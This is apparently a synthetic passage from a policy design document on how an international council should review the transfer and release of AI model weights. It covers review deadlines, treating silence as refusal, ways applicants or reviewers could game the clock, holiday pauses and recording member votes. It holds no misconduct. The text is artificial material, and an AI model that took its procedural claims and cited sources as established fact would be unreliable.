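Sending the ministry an encrypted copy of the model may be irreversible, even if the ministry has no key and can't run it. The lab can't prove that the ministry has deleted the file, and someone may eventually find a way to decrypt it. That is less far-fetched than it once seemed, given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography. If the review deadline passes without a decision, the transfer should therefore count as refused.

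Treating a missed deadline as refusal also means that a host government could block the transfer of a second copy by never answering, and a member might want that copy because it doesn't trust the host. Automatic referral limits this tactic, because ministers then have to vote within two weeks or let the request fail on the record. If a site is in immediate danger, Management can still move encrypted copies under the emergency rule on weights.

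### Abusing the clock

Management can try to start the clock with a thin file and hope that reviewers discover the gaps too late. The completeness check prevents the simplest version of this, but it also lets the Council's office stall by finding something new missing each time, so item 1 requires the office to list everything missing at once. Management should get the remaining days back if the office rejects a file for lacking information that wasn't on the checklist.

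A strict deadline can also push the real review into the period before filing. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025), in *Merger Control 2025*, explain that the European Commission tends to do much of its work in talks before a company files, so that it doesn't run out of time in the first phase. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023) provides for such talks, in strict confidence, if the companies ask for them. The talks can save time by uncovering problems early, but if they last three months, a 25-day review takes four months in total. A lab should publish the dates of both its first draft and its filing, and Management should be free to file at any time.

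Questions can have the same effect. If each one pauses the review for ten working days, four questions double the length of a 40-day review. The Council's office should get one pause of at most ten working days, for a single set of questions. It can ask more later, but these don't pause the review unless Management has withheld something the checklist required. Reviewers might respond by refusing difficult files just before the deadline, which hands the work back to the applicant. They should therefore have to name the problem when they refuse a file, and decide within ten working days on a new file that fixes it.

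Management could also file on 18 December, when half the reviewers are about to leave for the holidays. Counting deadlines in working days helps, but seven countries have different public holidays, so the statutes should pause review deadlines on fixed dates, such as 20 December to 6 January and the first half of August. The pause should apply only to reviewers, and the director must still be able to withdraw a model during it.

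Filing ten requests at once would overload the Council at any time of year. If the Council receives 12 requests a year and spends four weeks on each, about one will be open at any time, so a limit of three open requests would rarely delay an honest lab. For approvals that still come in a rush, Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators recheck decisions from a busy period before they take effect. The Council's office could do this in January for anything the Council approved in the second half of December.

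A member government may stay silent for political reasons. Suppose a release is popular with industry but frightens voters. If silence counts as approval, a minister can let the release through and later point out that the government never voted for it. The minister can also block it and blame the procedure if silence counts as refusal. The Council should record whether each government voted yes, voted no or failed to answer, and publish this with the decision unless secrecy prevents it.

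Publicity may not be enough to make a government vote if it would rather look slow than take sides. The statutes could add that if a member misses two deadlines in a row, its standing committee official must attend the next meeting and vote or formally abstain. Taking away the member's vote would be too harsh, because a small ministry may lack an expert who can understand the file. In that case the Council's office should offer a briefing before the deadline, since the effort is small compared with the harm of a wrong decision by default.
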